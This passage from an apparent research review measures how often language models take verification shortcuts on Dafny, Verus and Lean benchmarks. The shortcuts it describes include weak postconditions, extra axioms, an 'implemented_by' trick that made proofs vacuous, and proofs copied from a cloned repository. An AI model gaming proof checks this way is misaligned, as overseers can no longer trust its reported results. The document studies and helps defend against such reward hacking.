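Model size made no difference to reliance on weak contracts before reinforcement learning, but afterwards the smaller models relied on them more, under both rewards. With the verification reward, the smallest and largest models verified almost the same share of programs (about 93%), so the smallest model made up for its weaker proving ability by writing weaker contracts. This is the expected result if models take shortcuts because they can't do the task without them. The margin of error on each figure is four to seven percentage points, so the gap between the smallest and largest models is real, but the order of neighbouring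 sizes could be due to chance.

However, the experiment can't test whether larger models find more loopholes, because any model can find the shortcut of leaving out a postcondition. The largest model was also small compared with current frontier models.

Ma and colleagues instead studied rule-breaking in models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, using the same DafnyBench tasks, reward and audit for each. The paper shows the models' starting rates of audit failures, which range from 10% to 45% of submissions, only as a plotted curve. The team logged the verifier's and the audit's results for every submission, so it could calculate a shortcut rate for each model size without new runs.

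Even then, the comparison would show little about the effect of capability between 4 and 14 billion parameters, because the models in that range started with similar scores. Before training, the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters solved 43.4%, 43.4% and 41.8% of the held-out tasks that asked for both code and proof. The smallest model solved 13.9% and the largest 66.1%, but the largest came from a newer generation and trained with different settings. For example, the largest model could write at least twice as much text per response, so it was probably less likely to drop a clause by accident when retyping a long contract.

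### Successive releases on the same tasks

Many benchmarks report only strict passes, which set an upper limit on the shortcut rate. If a model strictly solves a share s of the tasks, the detector rejected at most 1 − s of its answers, and therefore at most 1 − s of its raw passes.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest series of results for Verus. General-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the missing proofs for 849 tasks extracted from eight verified systems, including operating-system components and a Kubernetes controller. Each answer had to pass both Verus and a cheat checker.

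| Model | Release | Strict success | Highest possible shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | 6% |

The ceiling is almost uninformative for o4-mini, because most of its failures were probably just proofs that didn't verify. It is useful for Opus 4.5, since at most 52 of that model's 849 answers could have been shortcuts that the checker caught. The ceiling is higher on harder tasks: when the team removed the human-written helper lemmas, Opus 4.5 solved only 41% of the tasks from the Kubernetes controller, so up to 59% of its answers there could have been such shortcuts.

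The test conditions may also explain part of the improvement across releases. The prompt told models not to cheat, and they could run the cheat checker before finishing. An instruction alone may not be enough, since *FATE* lists editing the given theorem among models' errors even where the prompt forbade it. Success also depends on the software around the model. Replacing a general coding agent with a specialised one raised o4-mini's success rate from 17% to 41% but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%.

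Dafny results show the same pattern at higher success rates. Ma and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 92.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 97.6% of their held-out DafnyBench tasks that required both code and proof. The audit could therefore have rejected at most 7.3% of Sonnet's final answers and 2.4% of Opus's. The audit accepts trivial answers to weak specifications, so these limits don't cover them.

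A strong model might do better on weak specifications by noticing trivial answers. Bursuc and colleagues tested this indirectly by running nine models on 4,006 Lean tasks from FVAPPS, a set of programming problems. They reported these results separately because the FVAPPS specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions.

| Model | Other Lean tasks | FVAPPS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9% | 38.0% |
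| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 10.7% | 6.1% |

GPT-5's success rate more than doubled on the weaker specifications, while GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. GPT-5 may have been better at spotting trivial answers, or the problems may have suited it better, since the two sets differ in more than the strength of their specifications. The FVAPPS tasks come with unit tests that the team didn't use here. Running them on the accepted programs would show how many were wrong, and whether GPT-5 had a larger share of them than GPT-5-mini.

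### Frontier agents on whole Lean repositories

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) report the most direct counts for frontier models. They translated 43 software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total, and gave each agent 90 minutes per project. In one mode the agent wrote both the code and the proofs, and in the other it only proved that supplied code was correct.

The grader copies the agent's work into a clean version of the project, which undoes any change to the specifications. It then rejects any proof that uses axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Finally, it screens the agent's new declarations for tricks such as redefining "less than or equal to" so that it always holds.

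Across all the runs, the axiom audit rejected 368 proofs and about 14,160 specifications passed, so the audit rejected about 2.5% of the finished proofs that reached it. This rate excludes proofs that depend on `sorry`, which the grader counts as unfinished, like blank answers.

Ye and colleagues report that 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed at its highest reasoning setting were rejected as cheating. For Claude Opus 4.8 the audit rejected 21 proofs, all in the mode that required both code and proofs. If the 14% applies to both modes and consists of axiom rejections, the remaining rejections must belong to GPT-5.5 at its medium setting and Claude Sonnet 5:

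| Agent | Projects fully solved, code and proof | Rejected proofs | Share of failures | Share of finished proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 27 of 43 | about 102 | 14% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 21 | 1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5, medium setting, and Claude Sonnet 5 together | 2 of 43 each | about 245 | 5% | 4.0% |

The strongest agent has the highest shortcut rate as a share of failures, but its rate as a share of finished proofs is about half that of the two weakest agents. Its share of failures is high because it has few failures and attempts nearly everything, whereas Opus 4.8 left most of its unsolved specifications without a proof. The rates among finished proofs are consistent with the view that weaker agents need shortcuts more, except that Opus 4.8 solved fewer projects than the strongest agent and had a lower rate.

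Most of the rejected proofs were probably of true claims. They were usually rejected because they used `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code. In a project that implements Base58, a way of writing data with 58 characters, GPT-5.5 used it to prove that converting each of the 58 digits to a character and back returns the same digit. The claim is true, and a pipeline that trusts Lean's compiler would have accepted the proof. GPT-5.5 lost credit for 28 specifications for this reason in a single run on that project, and four projects account for 232 of the 368 rejections. The rejection rates therefore depend heavily on how many projects have small finite domains that a program can check exhaustively.

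One case from the benchmark's development was much more serious. The task was to write a function that finds the cost of the cheapest path through a network. The agent defined its function as "the number that satisfies the specification, if there is one", which Lean accepts as a definition although no computer can run it. The agent then used the `implemented_by` keyword to make Lean run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm instead. The proofs were trivial because the function satisfied the specification by definition, and they did not cover the algorithm that would run.

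An axiom audit would not catch this trick, because the definition needs only a standard axiom. Tests would not have caught it either, since the algorithm's answers matched the reference program's on all 20,440 generated networks. A stricter specification wouldn't help, because the function would satisfy that by definition too. The grader now rejects any run that uses the keyword in the implementation files. This is the clearest sign in formal verification that a capable agent can find a subtle loophole, but a single incident doesn't show how often this happens.

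Strong agents can also make a proof easier without cheating. In five cases, an agent replaced the reference algorithm with a simpler, slower but correct one, and proved all 250 specifications. When required to use the reference algorithm, the same agents proved only 201. Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy, so they have an honest alternative to inventing an assumption.

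### Copied proofs

General-purpose agents can also find an existing proof and copy it. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) built 10,095 tasks from six open-source Verus projects and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-6 Sol cloned the original project's repository and copied its proofs in 11 preliminary attempts.

A copied proof is valid and proves the intended claim, so it isn't a proof shortcut, and it would pass both a kernel check and an axiom audit. But counting it as a solution would overstate the model's ability to write proofs. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues guarded against this in VeruSAGE-Bench by running each attempt in a container with no proofs from the target project. In the main experiments of *SeVerus*, GPT-6 Sol's successful proofs rarely reproduced the missing lemmas, which suggests that it was not copying them.

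The design of *SeVerus* could also test whether difficulty drives shortcuts within a single model. Each target has a series of levels, from proving one missing lemma to proving the target without any of the original lemmas. Silva and colleagues accept an answer only if Verus verifies it and a separate check finds no changed code, weakened specification or unsound construct. All three models succeeded less often when they had fewer of the original lemmas.

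If models take shortcuts mainly when they can't find an honest proof, the share of verified answers that fail the separate check should rise with each level. A count of these failures would have to exclude untouched `assume(false)` placeholders, as in the Vericoding benchmark.
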